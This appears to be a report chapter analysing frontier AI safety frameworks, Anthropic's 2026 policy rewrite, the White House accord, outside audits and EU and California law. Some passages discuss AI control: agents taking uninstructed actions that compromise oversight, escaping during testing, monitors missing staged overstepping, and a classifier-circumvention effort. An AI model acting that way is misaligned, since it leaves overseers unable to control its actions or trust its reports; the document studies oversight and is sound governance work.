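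| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
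| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary for safety. The criteria come from SaferAI, which also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42's framework came third, and its score might partly reflect that help, which Stelling and colleagues disclose.

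Every company scored below 25% for setting a limit on acceptable risk that an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues give an example of such a limit: a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. The companies mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which two managers could interpret very differently.

Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on searching for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk. Companies also scored low on measures against losing control of an AI system, with a median of 6%, because they tended to describe research they hoped to do. They did better on the procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%.

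### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling in the last row is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best provision any of the 12 companies has for each criterion. This hypothetical example has two companies and two criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models regularly | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Lets the board stop a release | 25% | 50% | 50% |
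| Overall | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Neither company scores more than 50%, but Company A could reach the ceiling of 62.5% by copying B's rule about the board, and B could reach it by copying A's testing schedule. Similarly, a company could score 54%, three times the median, by combining provisions already in the 12 real frameworks.

Some of the best provisions come from companies that few people consider leaders in AI safety. NVIDIA promises regular emergency drills. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The advanced companies could learn from these provisions, but a company whose models are far from dangerous may find it easy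 to promise strict rules it doesn't expect to need.

The ceiling is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what companies have already written. Scoring one company too generously on a criterion can raise the ceiling, but scoring a company too harshly doesn't lower it if another company scored best. Adding a thirteenth company could also raise it but never lower it. The best provisions may not work together, because a rule that suits a company with a strong board might fail at one where the founder controls the votes.

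### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would do badly. A company can also write down commitments that it doesn't keep. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

The scores also reflect whether a provision exists more than how good it is. A developer would score well on the relevant criteria for defining a threshold in detail, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass. It would also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it hired an auditor who knows little about AI.

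The choice of evidence affects the ranking too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers other safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's document has more explicit commitments on how threats might arise and on monitoring after release. But a one-point difference between written policies isn't a reliable guide to which company is safer to deal with. The study is most useful for finding particular gaps, since the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

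In 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, and a 2025 study scored their conduct against a rubric. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the study, companies kept their commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and worst on the security of model weights.

That study relied on companies' public disclosures, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Outsiders can examine a watermark in a company's images, but they can't see how it secures its servers. A developer with excellent security might also keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, though it could safely publish an auditor's conclusion without revealing how its defences work. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has done any security work.

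### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. The table gives some of the changes.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outsiders would test the safeguards | xAI "may" give approved outside testers unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
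| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | The threshold for AI research was a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils had a role in governance | An "appropriate governance function" has that role |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No rule on competitors' risks | A small increase in risk compared with competitors can help to justify a release |

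These changes lowered the companies' scores. Stelling and colleagues don't conclude that either company became less careful, because a company can improve its practices while simplifying its public documents. It may also have learned that an earlier threshold was poor. But neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it made the changes because it had learned something or just because it wanted more freedom.

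Removing the number matters even if nothing changes inside the company. Under the earlier text, a critic could have argued that AI progress had reached twice the 2020–2024 rate and asked Google DeepMind to respond, but now the company can reply that the acceleration was not "substantial".

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic changed its policy far more openly. The 34% score is for version 2.2, from May 2025, which the company replaced on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train models beyond certain thresholds unless adequate safeguards were ready. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) describes the end of this automatic stop as the most important change.

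The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for AI that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, across more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that such a team would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally.

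Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether this situation applies. If two developers were close in capability, both might be free to continue.

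Anthropic's main reason is that it can't control the total risk from AI by itself. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. TuttoTech reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same argument. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected, because tests in biology could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The US government had also become more interested in competition than in regulation, so a law was unlikely to bind all developers soon.

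The competitive argument is reasonable for a long halt, which could make a developer fall behind the leaders, but much less convincing for a delay of a few weeks or a safeguard that barely slows the work. Anthropic gave up the promise before a competitor had forced it to choose. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen".

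In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies would pose anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not regard them as hard commitments.

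In February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for getting around its own classifiers that was at least as effective as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company built an automated system and compared it with reward programmes that ran from April to September. Because the goal was specific and had a deadline, the public could have seen a failure. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and outsiders would need the findings from both the automated system and the reward programmes to verify its success.

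### The power to revise

Anthropic had also revised its policy after falling short of it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It considered the risk from the delay minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The change may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic itself decided to allow more time, whereas a regulator would make that decision for a deadline it had set.

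Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Other changes affected what the company measured. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing it with the previous report therefore have to check whether a different conclusion comes from changes in the models or in the thresholds.

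Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This is better than changing the policy without explanation, but it doesn't guarantee outsiders time to object. A 90-day notice period, with an exception for urgent safety improvements, would give them that time and still let the company correct its mistakes.

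### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He still regards the change as a broken promise, because people had relied on the earlier policy. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic believing the company would stop if its models became too dangerous. He also thinks the change will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments.

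Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise because of competition, which gives its rivals a reason to expect that it will do so again. This is a serious problem because Anthropic's own argument depends on coordination. It promises to do more when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so Anthropic and its competitors need to be able to believe each other's promises.

In a second post under the same title, thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also finds a tension between the two sets of measures. Anthropic presents its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low, so by its own account a company that does less is probably not doing enough. Even perfect behaviour by one company wouldn't keep the total risk low, as Anthropic could reply, but that doesn't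 make the company's own share of the risk acceptable.

According to TuttoTech, other observers worry that without a fixed stopping point, risk could rise too gradually to cause alarm. Each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and each release might seem sensible.

According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. A rigid rule can do harm if a company chose the threshold before it understood the risk. The company may then spend its time arguing about whether a model has technically crossed the threshold instead of dealing with the danger.

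Anthropic removed the automatic stop, but its current policy still lets it pause whenever it thinks it should. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But because a pause depends on the managers' judgement, customers, governments and rivals can't plan around it as they could around a rule, and they have no fixed test for whether the company should have paused earlier.

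### Whether developers should write their own rules

Supporters of company-written frameworks can point out that the science is young. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A standards committee might take years to agree on a test, which could be out of date for the latest models by then. The developers have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, and they can change a bad test within weeks. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the variety of frameworks may reveal which approaches work best.

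Company frameworks have also influenced other developers. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, hoping that others would follow and that such policies might become voluntary industry standards or inform laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks. General standards for managing AI contained little guidance on biological weapons or automated AI research, so if the companies had waited for better standards, they would probably have had no published plan for these risks.

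The main objection is that outsiders can't use these documents to compare companies or hold them to a fixed test. Two developers could each announce that their new model is below the threshold for automated AI research. One might mean that the model can't replace the company's entire research staff, and the other that progress hasn't accelerated "substantially". Both statements could be true whether the models are equally capable or have very different abilities. A year later, either company could change its threshold and make the same announcement about a more dangerous model.

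SaferAI's results suggest that both sides are right about different parts of the problem. For risk analysis and evaluation, the peer ceiling is only 39%, so even combining the best provisions from all 12 companies would leave most of the criteria unmet. The science here is probably too young for a detailed standard, and companies need room to experiment. For governance, the ceiling is 75% but the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear power companies have had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees for decades, and AI developers could adopt them without new science. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

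It would make sense to standardize the parts that companies already know how to do and leave the tests and thresholds more flexible. Common rules could require every developer to name the person responsible for each risk, publish its test results in a common format, explain every change to its framework and let an outsider check its work. Developers could still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, but readers would at least know what each company had measured and when it had changed its framework.

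Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work through voluntary schemes until governments require it.

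## Shared standards and outside checks for frontier developers

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. Their document covers incidents during a company's training or testing of an agent, and it gives every developer the same advice, which the companies' own frameworks can't do. Its title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", ExecutiveGov reports. The practices therefore apply to systems that already exist.

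### Ten practices for AI incidents

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). NIST and its partners built on documents that security teams already use, mainly version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, NIST's guide to responding to cyber incidents. Members of a NIST consortium who work on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback.

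The practices fall into five stages. The last column of the table gives approximate matches by subject, and the agencies themselves refer to the framework throughout their document.

| Stage | Practices | Examples | Closest functions in the Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what an agent can reach; assess the risks before a training run; hold drills | Govern, Identify, Protect |
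| Detect | 3–4 | Define what each agent may do; monitor it; test the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve logs and other evidence; shut down the activity and pause similar agents | Respond |
| Recover | 7 | Before restarting, check that the improved controls would have caught the incident | Recover |
| Report | 8–10 | Tell affected parties; notify the government; share information with the public | Respond, which includes reporting and communication |

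A developer that organises its security work around the framework can add these practices to its existing procedures. But some of them don't fit closely, because the framework's users mostly worry about attackers. National Law Review (2026) explains that in a cyber incident a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in what the agencies call a "control incident" the AI system is the source. A company could monitor its network carefully for intruders and never check what its own agent was doing. In the terms of NIST's mapping guide, the two kinds of monitoring probably only intersect, meaning that they partly overlap.

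The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on a task or its ability to oversee the work. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both definitions can cover harm outside computer security, such as an unauthorised payment.

"Uninstructed" here means that nobody, not even an attacker, directed the action. Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends money to a stranger. The payment would be a control incident if the agent made it without direction from anyone, but not if a fraudster had hidden an instruction in one of the invoices, because the agencies would then treat it as instructed. A developer therefore has to find the cause before it can classify the event, and two developers with similar evidence might classify it differently.

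Under the practices, a developer assesses the risks before a training run and starts only when its leaders find them acceptable. Those leaders make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also leaves that decision to its users.

Neither National Law Review nor ExecutiveGov describes a plan to record which developers adopt the practices. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with new AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The government could learn a lot about failures from these reports, but they would be a poor measure of adoption, because a developer might report an incident without following the other practices, or follow all ten and have nothing to report. Only a few companies train the most capable agents, so NIST could ask each of them every year which practices it uses and for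 which training runs.

The practices may still gain some legal weight. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days before the practices came out, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a broader agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, again uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will:

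1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
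4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes what they identify.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Putting the same four steps in one document is still useful, particularly the internal team, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied didn't provide for internal audit.

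The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described it as "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

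The September text, as Republic World quotes it, contains no deadlines. Administration officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026), which cites a White House statement.

| Date | What should happen | How firmly the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
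| 31 December 2026 | Each company announces a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls are in place | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance with the accord | Each company "will aim" to do so |

The accord's deadlines make it much easier to check, because on 1 January 2027 anybody can ask a company for the name of its auditor. However, companies should hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no fixed criteria to use. None of the four deadlines is for a finished audit, so a company could meet them all before an outsider has examined any models.

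### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai, whose firm sells such audits, calls this part of the accord a critical gap. The signatories promised independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give specialists several months with its models and records, while the other might pay for a week-long review of its policies by a firm that helped design its controls.

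Her commercial interest doesn't weaken this objection, since readers can check that the four commitments don't define "independent". It matters more for the remedy she proposes. Besides disclosure of conflicts, she wants minimum qualifications for assessors and outside review of their quality, and she suggests accreditation "where appropriate". She also accepts that accountants and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

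There is a reasonable case for starting without definitions, because very few people have audited a frontier developer and a strict test of experience in September 2026 might have left nobody to hire. Requiring accreditation might also have excluded small research groups that can test advanced models but have never audited a company's accounts or security. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord "is a start" and that the companies would do more, Duball reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

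This defence holds for auditors' competence but not for their independence. An auditor shouldn't examine controls it designed, and it must be able to report a bad finding directly to the board committee without asking management first. Accountants have had rules like these for decades, so the companies could have included both rules in September.

Another weakness is that the signatories will write the later standards themselves. All six would save money if the definition of an auditor stayed loose, so none has much to gain by insisting on a stricter one. It would be better for a standards body or NIST to write the definition after consulting the companies.

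### How a third-party compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide to what an outside check could involve. Published more than a year before the accord, it describes how an independent reviewer could find out whether a developer is following its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

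The reviewer first sets the criteria. Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We test each new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and our safety officer approves the results before release." The reviewer could use the whole sentence as a criterion or break it into three separate controls: a test took place, the safety officer saw the results, and the officer approved them before the release. Homewood and colleagues also describe a third method, in which the reviewer rates the maturity of each of the company's processes and compares the rating with a target.

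Next, the two sides agree on what the reviewer can see. The reviewer may see only the company's published policies and organisation charts, which show how it intends to govern itself. Internal reports show how it turns those intentions into procedures, and interviews show whether staff follow them. The deepest access includes monitoring systems and computer code. With published documents alone, the reviewer in the example could confirm little more than that the safety officer exists.

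The reviewer then gathers evidence. If the developer released five models during the year, the reviewer might ask for each model's test results and approval. If four models were approved before release and the fifth was approved two days after, the developer would have broken its own rule once in five releases, even if the late approval caused no harm.

The full report normally goes to the board and senior managers. The developer has to decide in advance how a failure will affect its plans. It could continue as planned, or delay certain releases until it complies in either key areas or every area. It also has to decide how much to publish, from nothing to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Homewood and colleagues set out three packages that a company could adopt.

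| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with experts in the relevant fields |
| What do they see? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, internal procedures and staff interviews | All of that, plus evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
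| What are the criteria? | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What follows from a failure? | No delay | Some delays until the company complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in all key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

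A company that chose the minimalist package could truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance. The announcement would be nearly useless, since the public wouldn't know the review's criteria or result. The accord's third commitment would probably allow something similar, because it doesn't mention publication.

A review can help a company even before it produces findings. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. A review can also reassure competitors. This could matter a great deal in frontier AI because some developers base how much risk they accept on what others have released, and Anthropic has made its promise to delay development depend on its rivals' progress.

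The main danger is a leak, because a reviewer may learn how a developer protects its models, and that knowledge would be valuable to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 for which a third party was responsible. They suggest precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as a supervised room for reading documents and a log of every file the reviewer opens. Cost is a smaller problem for the companies that signed the accord than for a start-up, because even a narrow review has some fixed costs.

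### Following a policy and having a good one

A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own policy. What Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review checks whether the policy is good enough. A company can pass both reviews, fail both, or pass only one, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | The policy is adequate | The policy is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed it | It ran demanding tests before release and held back a model that failed | It ran an easy test before release, as promised, and the test missed a dangerous ability |
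| The company broke it | It skipped a demanding test to meet a release date | It skipped an easy test that would have missed the danger anyway |

In 2024, for example, Anthropic ran tests three days late. A compliance reviewer would have recorded a failure, while an adequacy reviewer would have cared little about the delay and asked whether three months was the right interval between tests and whether the tests were any good.

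Companies that face only compliance reviews have a reason to write vague policies. A reviewer can easily show that a company missed a three-month deadline, but would struggle to show that it failed to test "regularly". A published adequacy review would remove much of this incentive, because the reviewer could criticise the word "regularly" itself.

The accord's external auditors have the narrower job. They will assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to leave their permitted area, and the monitor does so, an auditor who checks only whether it operates as intended would have no reason to object that half is far too few. The companies could close this gap by also asking their auditors to assess whether the controls are strong enough for the model in question.

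Adequacy is much harder to judge, because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are and which tests would reveal the danger. Two honest reviewers might reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. Adequacy is too important to leave unreviewed, but the potential for disagreement is a reason to publish the reviewers' reasoning and perhaps to hire more than one reviewer.

### What the law adds in Europe and California

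Some critics think better voluntary audits would not be enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, quoted by AP, thinks the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have taken a middle course, requiring a company to write and follow a safety policy but leaving it much freedom over the content.

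The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way.

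California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
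| What remains voluntary? | Signing the Code; the duties in the AI Act apply either way | Most of the framework's content, including the level of risk the developer accepts |
| Which standards does it cite? | Developers can rely on the Code until European harmonised standards for the AI Act replace it | "National standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", with none named |
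| What must the developer publish? | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, the reasons for any material change, and a report with each new model |
| Who checks? | The Commission's AI Office, which receives the fuller documents; outside evaluators also test many models | The state attorney general can sue; the law requires no outside audit |

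California's SB 53 comes close to making a compliance review a matter for the courts. A company that skips a test it promised to run breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each penalty would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for these duties to apply, so managers may worry more about bad publicity. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. A frontier developer that made a claim like SolarWinds' in California would therefore take a clearer legal risk than SolarWinds did.

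But the law does little to ensure that a framework is adequate. A developer must describe how its framework incorporates standards, but a short passage on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework would probably suffice, and neither sets a limit on dangerous capabilities. A developer can also weaken a promise it finds hard to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would at least have required an explanation for changes like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025.

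European officials can go further. They can ask whether a developer's measures are good enough to meet the Act's duties, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's third draft had already recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. The European approach is stronger on paper. Whether it works better in practice will depend on how many specialists the AI Office can hire, because regulators will have trouble rejecting a model report they can't understand.

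In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation after the accord and that Congress remained at an impasse.

### The Paris call for common standards

Six countries and ten companies promised in November 2026 to develop and follow common technical standards for frontier AI. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatories of this "Paris call", who include the leaders of Canada, France and Norway and executives of Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories also agreed to allow some independent testing and to give early warning of dangers, according to BetaKit. Non-sensitive test results would go into a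 public directory, which would help outsiders compare models if the developers ran the same tests.

Common standards could supply what the White House accord lacks, such as a shared definition of an auditor. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed, so the other four have not promised to follow any standards that emerge from Paris.

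### A scorecard for the accord

In early 2027 the signatories will be able to announce that they have met their first deadlines. A scorecard would help readers judge these announcements. It needs to include the total against which adoption is counted, dated evidence, the scope of the audits and a measure of outcomes.

The participation rate depends on which developers are counted as able to take part. If only signatories are counted, the rate is 100% by definition. Stelling and colleagues found 12 companies with published safety frameworks, and six of them have signed the accord, a rate of 50%. Their study named 20 companies in all, including those without a framework, and six out of 20 is 30%. Each figure is correct, but the 30% figure is the most relevant to global risk because a dangerous model could come from a company that has signed nothing.

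Dated evidence means a public document for each company and each commitment, so six companies and four commitments make 24 entries. A promise to act later would score zero, an announcement from the company one point, and confirmation by a named outsider with access to the evidence two points. The maximum total would be 48.

To report the audit scope, each company would publish the auditor's name, any other business it has with the auditor, the models and development stages the auditor examined, and anything left out. The scope should include training and internal testing, the stages that the October practices cover. An audit of released products alone could miss an agent that escaped during a test months before release.

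The outcome measure could use the agencies' new definition of a control incident. Simply counting incidents would be unfair because a developer that runs more agents will tend to have more incidents, and one with poor monitors will notice fewer. In this hypothetical example, each auditor instead stages 50 harmless exercises in which a test agent oversteps its limits, and records how many the monitors catch.

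| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that agents ran in training and testing | 2 million | 2 million |
| Control incidents found | 9 | 4 |
| Staged exercises caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Estimated incidents, found and missed | 9 / 0.9 = 10 | 4 / 0.2 = 20 |
| Estimated incidents per million hours | 5 | 10 |

Developer B reports fewer than half as many incidents as Developer A, but its true rate is probably about twice as high. This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones, and it would be rough with so few incidents. It would still be better than the raw count, because a developer can keep its raw count low by not looking for incidents.

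The next table applies the scorecard to the accord, using the White House's statement of 3 December.

| Item | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denominator | Six signatories, or 30% of the 20 developers that Stelling and colleagues named |
| Dated evidence | 0 of 48 points, because the statement contains only promises with future dates |
| Audit scope | No scope for any company; the accord covers training and deployment in general terms |
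| Outcome measure | None |

The score is zero partly because of timing. Some companies may already have a suitable board committee or internal team, and they could earn points immediately by publishing the details. If all six met every deadline and announced it, the total would rise to 24 on 1 February 2027. The remaining 24 points would have to come from outsiders, and the last two rows could stay blank indefinitely because nobody has set a date for them.

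Entries should also expire after a year unless a company renews them. In 2023 and 2024, companies made similar voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.
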